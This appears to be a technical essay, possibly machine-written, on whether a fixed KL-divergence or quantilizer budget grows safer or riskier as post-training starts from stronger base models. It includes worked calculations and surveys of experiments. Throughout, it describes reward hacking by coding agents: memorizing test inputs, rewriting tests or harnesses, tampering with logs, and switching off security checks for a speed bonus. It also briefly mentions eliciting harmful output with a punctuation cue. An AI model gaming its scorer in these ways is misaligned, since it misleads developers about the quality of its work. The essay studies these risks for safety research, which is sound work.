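# Whether stronger base models make a fixed conservatism budget safer or riskier

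## What a conservatism budget is and the two arguments about stronger models

A conservatism budget is a fixed limit on how far training may move an AI system away from a reference, usually a language model fresh from pretraining or a lightly adjusted copy of one. Developers set such limits because the score that training optimizes never quite matches what they want, and a system that pursues the score hard enough tends to find responses that score well but aren't what the developers want. Developers can keep the same limit when they switch to a stronger pretrained model. One argument is that this makes the budget safer, because a stronger model doesn't have to move as far from the reference to behave well. The opposing argument is that the budget becomes riskier, because a stronger model is better at search and so finds more flaws in the score within the same limit.

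### Models, rewards and exploits

A language model assigns probabilities to the text that could come next. In pretraining, developers train it to predict an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and the result is the base model. All later training is post-training. Some of it shows the model good examples, and some is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. At every stage the model is also a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. The reference policy is the one the budget measures distance from.

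Take a coding assistant. A developer asks it for a piece of software, runs automated tests on what it writes, and rewards it for the tests that pass. The pass rate is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the developer actually wants, software that works when people use it. The proxy gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward, on a common scale. (Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, define the gap with the opposite sign.)

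*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to this gap. It has thirty programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, each with two test suites. The coding agent sees only the first suite, which tests features one at a time, such as selecting, joining and grouping records in a database. The hidden suite tests the same features in combination, such as in a single database query, and requires nothing beyond the written specification. An implementation that meets the specification should therefore pass both suites, and the difference in pass rates shows how much the visible score overstates the quality of the agent's work.

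An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. One agent in these experiments was asked for a compiler and produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several easier exploits for coding agents: retrieving the original human fix, reading leaked metadata about it, modifying the tests or the program that runs them, and fitting the code to the visible tests alone. In some of these cases the final code may be correct, and the fault lies in how the agent got it.

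### Measuring distance from the reference

The usual measure of distance is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). Write π for the policy after training and π₀ for the reference policy. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. For each response, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, then averages these logarithms using the new policy's probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

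Suppose a reference policy writes genuine solutions 10% of the time, and training raises that to 90%. Genuine solutions contribute 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.98 nats to the KL divergence, and all other responses contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = −0.22, for a total of 1.76 nats. Reaching 90% requires only 0.37 nats from a start of 50%, but 3.82 nats from a start of 1%. The divergence needed to make good behaviour reliable is the base model's required divergence.

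These figures are minimums, reached when training rescales the probabilities of the two groups and leaves the relative odds within each group unchanged. A change in commenting style also uses up nats, without improving the software. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same point about changes unrelated to the reward, which increase KL divergence without improving either the proxy reward or the true one.

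### The kinds of budget

A KL cap is a hard limit. Training maximizes the proxy reward over policies whose divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts, is at most some number of nats. With a KL coefficient, usually written β, training instead maximizes the proxy reward minus β times the divergence, so a small β means a loose budget. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) compares the two problems, and their ideal solutions have the same form. Both multiply each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the total is one. Under a cap, β takes whatever value makes the divergence equal to the cap.

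Suppose passing all the tests earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and β is 0.25. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of passing by e⁴, about 55. An assistant that passed 10% of the time now passes 86% of the time, having moved 1.58 nats. That distance follows from β, the rewards and the starting pass rate, whereas a cap fixes the distance and lets β adjust.

Early practice mixed the two. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% per step until the divergence matched the target. Later developers mostly went back to a small constant β. Several 2026 training recipes for agents that use tools over many turns, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty altogether. Lambert and colleagues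 tried a small penalty on such an agent and found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. A coding assistant trained without the penalty has no explicit KL budget, but it may still stay fairly close to its starting point because reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions near the original policy.

A quantilizer instead ranks the responses of a reference distribution by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, suggests a reference distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference and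 the divergence from it is at most ln(1/q).

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest method to run. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The standard formula for its divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000, where the formula gives about 10 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound. In its example, two outcomes are equally likely, one scoring 1 and the other 0. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing. Pass/fail tests have the same structure, because once a sample passes, further samples cannot beat it. The formula is accurate when rewards are finely graded, there are no ties and each individual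 response is very unlikely.

| Budget | What the developer fixes | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| KL cap | a maximum in nats | at most that maximum |
| KL coefficient | a price β per nat | depends on the reward on offer and the starting point |
| Quantilizer | the fraction q | at most ln(1/q): 2.30 nats at q = 0.1, 4.61 at q = 0.01 |
| Best-of-n | the number of samples n | at most ln n − (n−1)/n: 1.40 nats at n = 10, 3.62 at n = 100 |

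Impact allowances also limit an agent's departure from a reference, but their reference is a state of the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. Designers can also compare with the starting state, or with the world as it would be had the agent never acted. The choice of reference affects what agents do. In the experiments of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), some agents penalized for departing from the starting state took sushi off a conveyor belt when they should have left it there. None of these references changes when a developer changes the base model. The dispute about stronger base models therefore mainly concerns KL budgets and quantilizers, including best-of-n, whose reference is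 the new model itself.

### What "stronger" can mean

A new base model can be stronger in four ways, and they do not have to arrive together.

A stronger base model can be more likely to behave well before any further training. If it already writes a genuine solution to half the requests instead of a tenth of them, it needs to diverge less from the reference policy to reach good behaviour. A related quantity is coverage, the probability that the reference policy gives to high-quality responses.

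Exploits can also be more likely at the start. A model trained on more code has also been trained on more text about test harnesses and version histories, so it may try a shortcut before any reward has encouraged one. The base exploit rate is the probability that it does so.

The search can be better, in that training or sampling finds high-scoring responses with fewer attempts or fewer nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization, and they advise against using nats to compare methods. Better search can bring training closer to the exponentially reweighted policy described above but never past it, because that policy earns the highest expected proxy reward possible at its divergence.

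Finally, a stronger base model may improve the reward model as well as the policy, because developers typically build learned reward models by fine-tuning a language model. This doesn't apply when a fixed test suite does the scoring.

### The optimistic argument

1. Stronger base models need less optimization. On the same task, the assistant that starts at 50% reaches 90% for about a tenth of the nats needed from 1%. Behind this premise stands the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all knowledge and ability and post-training mostly selects among them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives it a formal version and finds that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only kilobytes of information.

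2. A smaller need leaves less room for exploitation. Optimization raises the probability of whatever the proxy reward favours, exploits included, so less of it should mean fewer exploits. This can be read in two ways. Either the developer lowers the budget as the need falls, or the budget stays where it was and the spare nats do no harm.

3. Exploits do not become likelier as fast as good behaviour. Say that genuine solutions go from 10% to 50% between two base models, while tampering with the tests goes from 0.1% to 0.2%. Tampering has doubled, yet genuine solutions are now 250 times as common as tampering, up from 100 times. Had tampering risen to 1%, the ratio would have fallen to 50.

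4. The base model is a trustworthy reference. Staying close to it helps only if its own behaviour is acceptable, and MIRI cautions that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of reference distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on quantilizers made from language models, puts the requirement strictly: one should be able to sample many times and never hit a bad output. A prompt asking for the plan of a good person may still yield the plan of someone who only thinks of himself as good.

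Another forum post, *we need to rl less*, makes a related but informal argument. It hypothesizes that recent models exploit their rewards because developers train them on tasks at the edge of their competence, where one attempt usually fails but at least one of 64 usually succeeds. The post recommends tasks that a model passes in about four attempts. In the terms used here, making success certain requires roughly ln 64, or 4.2 nats, in the first case and ln 4, or 1.4 nats, in the second. A more capable model would get that reduction without any change to the tasks. The post supports its hypothesis with recent incidents and an analogy to schoolchildren, but not with a controlled comparison.

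### The opposing argument

Someone who holds the opposing view can accept that a stronger base model needs fewer nats to reach good behaviour and still worry about the rest of the budget.

1. The proxy reward keeps flaws that a policy can exploit. Any practical scoring procedure squeezes a rich objective into a few numbers, as Wang and colleagues stress, and so gives the same score to very different behaviour. A valid proof and a fabricated one can both earn full marks. A new base model does not repair the test suite.

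2. A stronger model finds those flaws more readily. Wang and colleagues call the search pressure of powerful policies "optimization amplification". They describe an escalation as capability grows, from padding answers with words that raters happen to like, through fabricated reasoning, to rewriting tests and tampering with logs.

3. Exploits fit inside the budget. KL divergence depends on how much probability moves and not on what the responses do, so the 1.76 nats that take genuine solutions from 10% to 90% would do exactly the same for tampering. Gao and colleagues warn that very small, well-targeted changes could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. A reply in the forum thread *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* offers an intuition about why: the penalty mostly acts sentence by sentence, so it keeps the prose natural and can leave in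 place a plan, set out in beautiful paragraphs, to cheat.

4. Nats that good behaviour no longer needs go to exploits, and a stronger model's exploits do more damage. Under a fixed cap, training has reason to keep moving as long as some responses still score higher than others. On the damage, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than the model underneath. Asked for the work of an exceptional biologist and sampled often enough, a language model may return the work of a biologist too capable to exist today, or of a deceptive AI posing as one.

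## Whether stronger base models need less optimization

The first premise of the optimistic argument is partly arithmetic and partly empirical. It holds only if stronger base models start out behaving well more often, and if training reaches good behaviour without moving the model much further than necessary.

### The minimum cost in nats

Suppose the reference policy gives good responses a total probability of p. Removing the bad responses and making each good one 1/p times as likely ensures that every response is good, with the smallest possible KL divergence from the reference policy. The log probability ratio is then ln(1/p) for every remaining response, so the KL divergence, which is the average of these ratios, is also ln(1/p).

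No other policy does it for less. Let q be any policy that produces only good responses, and let π₀⁺ be the reference policy with the bad responses discarded and the rest scaled up. Then

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀⁺) + ln(1/p).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q and π₀⁺ are the same policy.

Reaching certainty takes 4.61 nats from a starting probability of p = 0.01, 2.30 from 0.1, 0.69 from 0.5 and 0.11 from 0.9. Doubling p always reduces the requirement by 0.69 nats, so going from 1% to 2% reduces it as much as going from 50% to 100%. Aiming for 99% instead of certainty lowers the requirement only slightly, to 4.50 nats from a start of 1% and 0.64 from a start of 50%.

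A KL cap limits the average divergence over prompts. A base model's average success rate gives only a lower bound on the divergence needed to make success certain. A model that succeeds half the time on every prompt needs 0.69 nats. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half has the same average success rate but needs 2.31 nats. If the model never succeeds on some prompt, no finite budget makes success certain on every prompt.

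When the KL coefficient is fixed, a weaker base model ends up with a worse result. With the same β and rewards that took the coding assistant from 10% to 86%, a model that starts at 50% reaches 98%, and one that starts at 1% reaches 36%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion in a theoretical analysis of planning. A KL penalty limits the probability of any step to which the base model gives low probability, including valid steps. The penalty preserves diversity and helps generalization when the base model is capable, but it may hold back learning when the base model is weak.

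### How close training comes to the minimum

Policy gradient methods are the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that these methods tend towards solutions close to the original model even without a penalty for moving away from it. They first prove that rejection sampling, which draws responses and keeps only the successes, yields the successful policy closest to the original in KL divergence. This is the ln(1/p) policy derived above. They then prove that policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. The second proof assumes that the representable policies form a convex set and meet some regularity conditions, and a large neural network may not satisfy either assumption. The intuition, which carries over more easily, is that training reweights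 responses the model already produces and so is unlikely to reach a distant solution.

When the reward is a proxy, "successful" means high-scoring. The successful policy closest to the base model therefore keeps any exploits that earn full marks, in the same proportion to genuine solutions as in the base model.

Experiments support this tendency. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, with no KL penalty. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples from another source. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had moved the model much less in KL divergence and damaged its other abilities less.

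They also built a toy version in which they could calculate the exact minimum. A small network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any label of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were perfect. Fine-tuning on labels from the closest perfect policy preserved more of the network's earlier ability than reinforcement learning did. KL divergence predicted the loss of earlier ability very well in this setting (R² = 0.96), so reinforcement learning probably stopped near the minimum but not at it. That prediction uses KL(π₀ ‖ π), while the theorem and the usual budget use KL(π ‖ π₀).

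In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a reason why training without a penalty might overshoot. In their mathematical model, a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on a problem with a vanishingly small KL penalty keeps all the valid strategies in their original proportions, whereas training with no penalty collapses the policy onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. If two valid strategies start with probabilities of 6% and 4%, keeping both gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of ln(1/0.10), or 2.30 nats, while collapsing onto the first gives ln(1/0.06), or 2.81 nats.

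Measurements on 8B models in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) are consistent with this. Runs with a larger KL coefficient reached the same training reward at a lower KL divergence. A run's KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to how much divergence the task required, and a developer who estimates the required divergence from an unpenalized run will probably overestimate it.

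### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers debated how large p is in real base models before anyone framed the question in nats. LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023) showed that a thousand examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions well. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, good responses already have a fair probability in the base model, and post-training needs to change it only a little.

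*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the vague terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a measure of program length. It defines a task's complexity at a given score as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. The program can be much shorter if it can use a pretrained model's weights without counting them toward its length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, with access to those weights, many tasks that would otherwise need long programs need only short ones. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the measurements are upper bounds from the best programs the researchers could construct. Some of these contain a compressed prompt, some compressed training data with code to train on it, and some a small set of extra weights.

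The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Three base models, SmolLM3-3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems correctly without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. One of roughly 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

Reaching a model's best score can take a far longer program. Olmo3-7B needed about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K, and SmolLM3-3B kept improving up to 6.2 gigabytes. After the 3B and 7B models went through ordinary post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Some of that drop in useful program length may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training problems.

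*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Its experiments fine-tuned models of several sizes from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples. Performance kept rising as a power law in the number of examples. With suitable post-training, the models also became much better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions. Nathan Lambert similarly objected in 2025 that if the base model already had the ability, a little fine-tuning should be enough to reach the best achievable performance, but on many tasks it isn't.

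The task-complexity reply is that the definition should include the target score, since the last few points on a task may take any amount of information. This narrows the hypothesis but preserves it. After pretraining, a model needs little more information to reach a good score, though it can still need a lot to reach the best ones. The premise about stronger base models still holds, because it only requires that the information needed to reach a given score falls as base models improve.

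The same formula applies to new knowledge. If a base model has no information about a four-digit code, it gives the right answer a probability of one in 10,000, and making that answer certain requires a divergence of 9.2 nats. If the code was in the pretraining data and the model produces it half the time, the required divergence is 0.69 nats. The critics' examples therefore require a high divergence, which training the base model on more text can reduce.

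### Small interventions that recover most of the gain

Several experiments since then have asked how little one has to change in a model to get most of what reinforcement learning achieves.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all of a model's weights and trained only a handful of numbers, each controlling a fixed random adjustment to the weights. Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. One explanation they offer is that the model already had the knowledge and only needed a different style, such as writing longer answers.

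The starting point was a Qwen model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, not a base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems.

The results of this experiment favour the view that stronger base models need less optimization. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of what full fine-tuning achieves. Averaged across six maths benchmarks, training 16 parameters gave the 3B model 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 13 gave the 7B model 66%.

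Instead of training, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a small amount of random noise to every weight in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B. They made a thousand such versions of each model and counted how often a task score went up. The share of helpful changes rose steadily with model size. Choosing the best versions from several thousand and letting them vote matched standard reinforcement learning on many tasks, although some of the gain came from better formatting of answers. The versions that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others.

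All models received the same amount of noise per weight, which complicates the comparison across sizes. A 32B model has 64 times as many weights as a 0.5B model, so its random changes were about eight times as long when measured across all the weights together. Larger models had more good solutions, but within a larger neighbourhood.

Another approach steers the model while it writes, without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared a base model's choice of each next token (a word or part of a word) with that of a model trained to reason. Where the two disagreed, a classifier picked a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and they shifted the base model's internal activity in the direction associated with that step. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering about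 5–12% of tokens recovered roughly 76% of their improvement over the base model. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, steering recovered 11%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation installs new ones.

Here the trend with size is reversed. The 0.5B model needed steering on 5–7% of its tokens, and the 32B model on about 12%. On the MATH500 problem set, the share of the improvement that steering recovered fell from 95% at 0.5B to 60% at 32B. The 32B model had more to gain (from 61% to 96% accuracy, compared with 27% to 37% for the 0.5B model), so the two recovery percentages are not directly comparable. Still, these results do not support the idea that larger models need less intervention.

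The smallest intervention changes only the first two tokens of the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for openings that base models were already likely to produce and chose the one after which sampled answers agreed with one another most often. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Starting answers this way raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. A similar opening raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%. They found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

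These cues work because of what was in the training data. In data from a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples opened with "Okay". When the researchers replaced that word with "chicken" throughout the data and retrained, the accuracy of answers that opened with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Changing a base model's training data can therefore make it easier to elicit without changing its size.

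Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. If the opening is treated as a single choice, those shifts amount to a divergence of 0.68 and 1.20 nats, which is small compared with the budgets in use. The divergence between the base model and the trained one also peaked at the first two tokens and stayed low afterwards. But answers that began with the cue averaged 6,700 tokens, so a divergence of only 0.001 nats per token would add 6.7 nats over the rest of such an answer, several times the divergence from the opening.

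Eliciting bad behaviour can also take little optimization. Given harmful requests, Olmo-3-7B produced harmful content 0.2% of the time after the reasoning cue and 42.4% of the time after a variant of "Okay" that differed only in punctuation and spacing.

### Training steps at different sizes

*Ring-Zero* (2026) contains the largest direct comparison of base models. Tang, Cao and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning, with no human-written solutions, to a base model with 104 billion parameters and one with 1 trillion. The larger model solved 89% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, after 3,600 training steps. The smaller one solved 72% after 5,200. Measured in training steps, the larger model needed less optimization to reach a higher score.

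The model may or may not have needed fewer nats. The first stage of training applied a small penalty for KL divergence, but measured it from a recent copy of the model itself, renewed every 400 steps. This penalty limits how fast the model moves between renewals but puts no fixed limit on how far it ends up from the base model. When the penalty was removed in a test on the 104B model, training collapsed. The second stage omitted the penalty on the grounds that it would restrict exploration.

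Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, show how loosely training steps can track KL divergence in nats. They trained small models from scratch on millions of simple puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures another tool is more likely to work. Because they wrote all the training games, they could set exactly how often a base model would switch tools. They then applied reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, comparing several attempts at each puzzle as a group. The model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins.

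The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted whether a run would learn. About 10 groups gave a 10% chance of learning, 35 gave 50% and 80 gave 90%. When the same 102,400 attempts were split into groups of 4, 9 of 10 runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 10 for groups of 256. The good behaviour was equally rare at the start in both cases, so reaching it took the same number of nats, and the difference in success came only from the grouping.

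The rarity of the switch affected training much more than it affected the required divergence. When the switch appeared at one in 23 of the relevant decisions in the training games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. At one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did, and training made the switch even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it from one in 232. Making the switch certain at such a decision requires a divergence of 3.1 nats from a starting rate of one in 23 and 5.4 nats from one in 232. A stronger base model may therefore greatly reduce the training needed but lower the required divergence by only two or three nats.

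### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills

If reinforcement learning gave models abilities that the base model lacks, p would be close to zero for those abilities, and the optimization required, measured in nats, would be very large. Part of the evidence for this comes from repeated sampling. Tang and colleagues tracked the share of problems that their model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. That share rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They call the two phases "discovery" and "sharpening".

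Cheng and colleagues found mixed results from training a 14B Qwen model and a 12B Gemma model. On many maths benchmarks, training raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen base model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. When they sorted solutions by main idea, they found that the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses took an approach that was absent from 16 base-model responses to the same question.

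Optimization can change which problems a model solves without teaching it new skills. An approach that the base model takes 5% of the time is missing from 16 samples in 44% of cases. Cheng and colleagues also prove that reweighting existing strategies can raise or lower the share of problems solved in many attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. Raising the rate to once in 1,000 increases that chance to 64% and uses only 0.0014 nats. A jump in what a model can solve with many attempts may therefore look like a new skill but use almost none of the budget. Raising the rate from once in 10,000 to every attempt would still use 9.2 nats.

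Even Tang and colleagues, who argue for discovery, describe it as unlocking abilities that lay dormant after pretraining. They add that reinforcement learning cannot invent a proof technique that is missing from the pretraining data.

### Size and nats together

A conservatism budget limits KL divergence, which measures how far a model's behaviour has moved. Most of these experiments instead measure program length or parameter counts, which show how much one has to specify to change the model. A small specification can change behaviour a lot. A request to answer in French takes fewer than 200 bits to write down, but it moves an English-speaking model to responses it would almost never have given. Similarly, a single trained number can alter every response if it is large enough.

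| Study | What it counts | Model sizes | Trend as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | nats | 3B (language tasks) | not tested |
| *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* | nats | 8B | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues (opening cues) | nats at each token | 7B and 14B, different families | not isolated |
| *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* | bits of program | 3B, 7B and 32B, two families | not isolated |
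| Morris and colleagues | trained parameters | several within one family | fewer needed |
| Gan and Isola | share of random weight changes that help | 0.5B to 32B | rises |
| Venhoff and colleagues | share of tokens steered | 0.5B to 32B | does not fall |
| Tang and colleagues | training steps | 104B and 1T | fewer needed |

The experiments that compare model sizes within a family don't measure divergence in nats, but the starting accuracies that Venhoff and colleagues report for four Qwen2.5 base models allow a rough estimate. On GSM8K, the 0.5B model answered 25% correctly, the 1.5B model 52%, the 7B model 72% and the 32B model 70%. Taking these as p gives required divergences of about 1.39, 0.66, 0.34 and 0.36 nats. The same calculation on MATH500 gives 1.30, 0.94, 0.45 and 0.49.

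The true figures are probably higher, because some problems are much harder for the models than others, and a single answer per problem is a crude measure of p. Even so, the required divergence falls by about two thirds or more between 0.5B and 7B and then stops falling, because the 32B model starts out no more accurate than the 7B one. To find out whether a new base model needs a smaller budget, a developer would do better to sample from it and measure p than to look at its size.

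The behaviour the developer samples for also matters. Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths problems with known answers, where a good response is a correct one. For a coding assistant, p is the rate of genuine solutions, and automated tests will overstate it if they also pass exploits.

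## What happens to the budget that good behaviour does not use

If a stronger base model needs fewer nats to behave well, a developer who keeps the old budget has some left over. The optimistic argument's second premise is that a smaller need leaves less room for exploitation. Whether that is true depends on what the developer holds constant.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) notes that varying the KL coefficient recovers the best policy under every KL cap, so the two rules are equivalent for any single base model. They differ when the base model changes, because a cap fixes the distance from the base model while a coefficient fixes the penalty per unit of distance. Under a third rule, stopping at a target score, both the distance and the penalty can change.

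### A fixed cap

Making a working solution certain uses ln(1/p) nats, where p is the probability that the coding assistant writes one at the start. With a cap of 5 nats, a weaker version that starts at 1% uses 4.61 nats and has 0.39 left. A stronger version that starts at 50% uses 0.69 nats and has 4.31 left.

Now suppose that 2% of working solutions also switch off a slow security check, and that the scorer gives a small bonus for speed. These solutions pass the tests and earn the bonus, but they are worse software. Once every response is a working solution, making them all switch off the check uses a further ln(1/0.02), or 3.91 nats, and only the stronger assistant has that much left under the cap.

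The two amounts of budget used add together, as they did in the proof that ln(1/p) is the minimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a more general rule that also covers policies that split their probability between two non-overlapping groups of responses.

The weaker assistant isn't safe either. Its remaining 0.39 nats are enough to raise the share of solutions that skip the check from 2% to 24%, because skipping the check some of the time uses much less of the budget than skipping it every time.

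Other exploits replace good behaviour instead of accompanying it. An assistant that rewrites the tests may not have written a working solution. If it rewrites them 0.1% of the time before training, raising that to 100% takes ln(1/0.001), or 6.91 nats, whatever the value of p. A cap of 5 nats limits both assistants to tampering at most 80% of the time.

Unused budget is a problem mainly when some exploit scores higher than honest work. With a pass/fail score, a policy that always passes already has the maximum, so moving further from the reference earns nothing, but a loose cap still allows it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that all policies that always pass earn the same score, including one that gives the same passing response every time. If the model cannot represent the passing policy closest to the base model, strong optimization may push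 it towards a few responses that are easy to represent.

In Dymetman's toy model, nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three of the valid sequences. With a coefficient of 0.1, it put 97% on one. If a favoured sequence were an exploit, it could receive most of the probability without scoring any higher than a genuine solution.

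Under a fixed cap, the optimistic argument holds only if no exploit outscores genuine work and training stays near the reference once it has reached the top score. If exploits do score higher, the developer has to lower the cap as the base model improves. Lowering it only limits the damage, because training within a smaller KL limit still maximizes a faulty proxy reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes.

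### A fixed price per nat

With a KL coefficient β, the exponentially reweighted policy described earlier is the one that maximizes

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ),

where R is the proxy reward. The probabilities must sum to one, which brings in a multiplier c. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β( ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + c = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

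π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation. Dymetman adds an identity that confirms the maximum by showing that any other policy q falls short of it by β times the KL divergence from q to the ideal policy.

The number Z cancels when one compares two responses a and b:

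π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp( (R(a) − R(b))/β ).

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If a worse response has a higher proxy reward than a better one, training makes the worse response more likely relative to the better one.

When the two rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio stays as it was in the reference policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this holds for every coefficient. So if the reference policy gives good responses with probability p and exploits with probability e, and both earn the same reward, exploits make up

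e/(e + p)

of the rewarded output after training. For the weaker assistant, with p = 0.01 and e = 0.001, that is 9.1%. For the stronger one, with p = 0.5 and the same e, it is 0.2%. If the stronger assistant's exploit rate is also 50 times as high, at 0.05, the share is 9.1% again. With equal rewards, the optimistic argument therefore depends entirely on its third premise, that exploits don't become likelier as fast as good behaviour.

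When an exploit earns b more reward than genuine solutions, its odds rise by a factor of exp(b/β). With b = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the factor is 7.4, which raises the exploit share from 9.1% to 42% for the weaker assistant and from 0.2% to 1.5% for the stronger one. With the same b and β = 0.05, the factor is about 22,000, and exploits make up 98% of even the stronger assistant's rewarded output.

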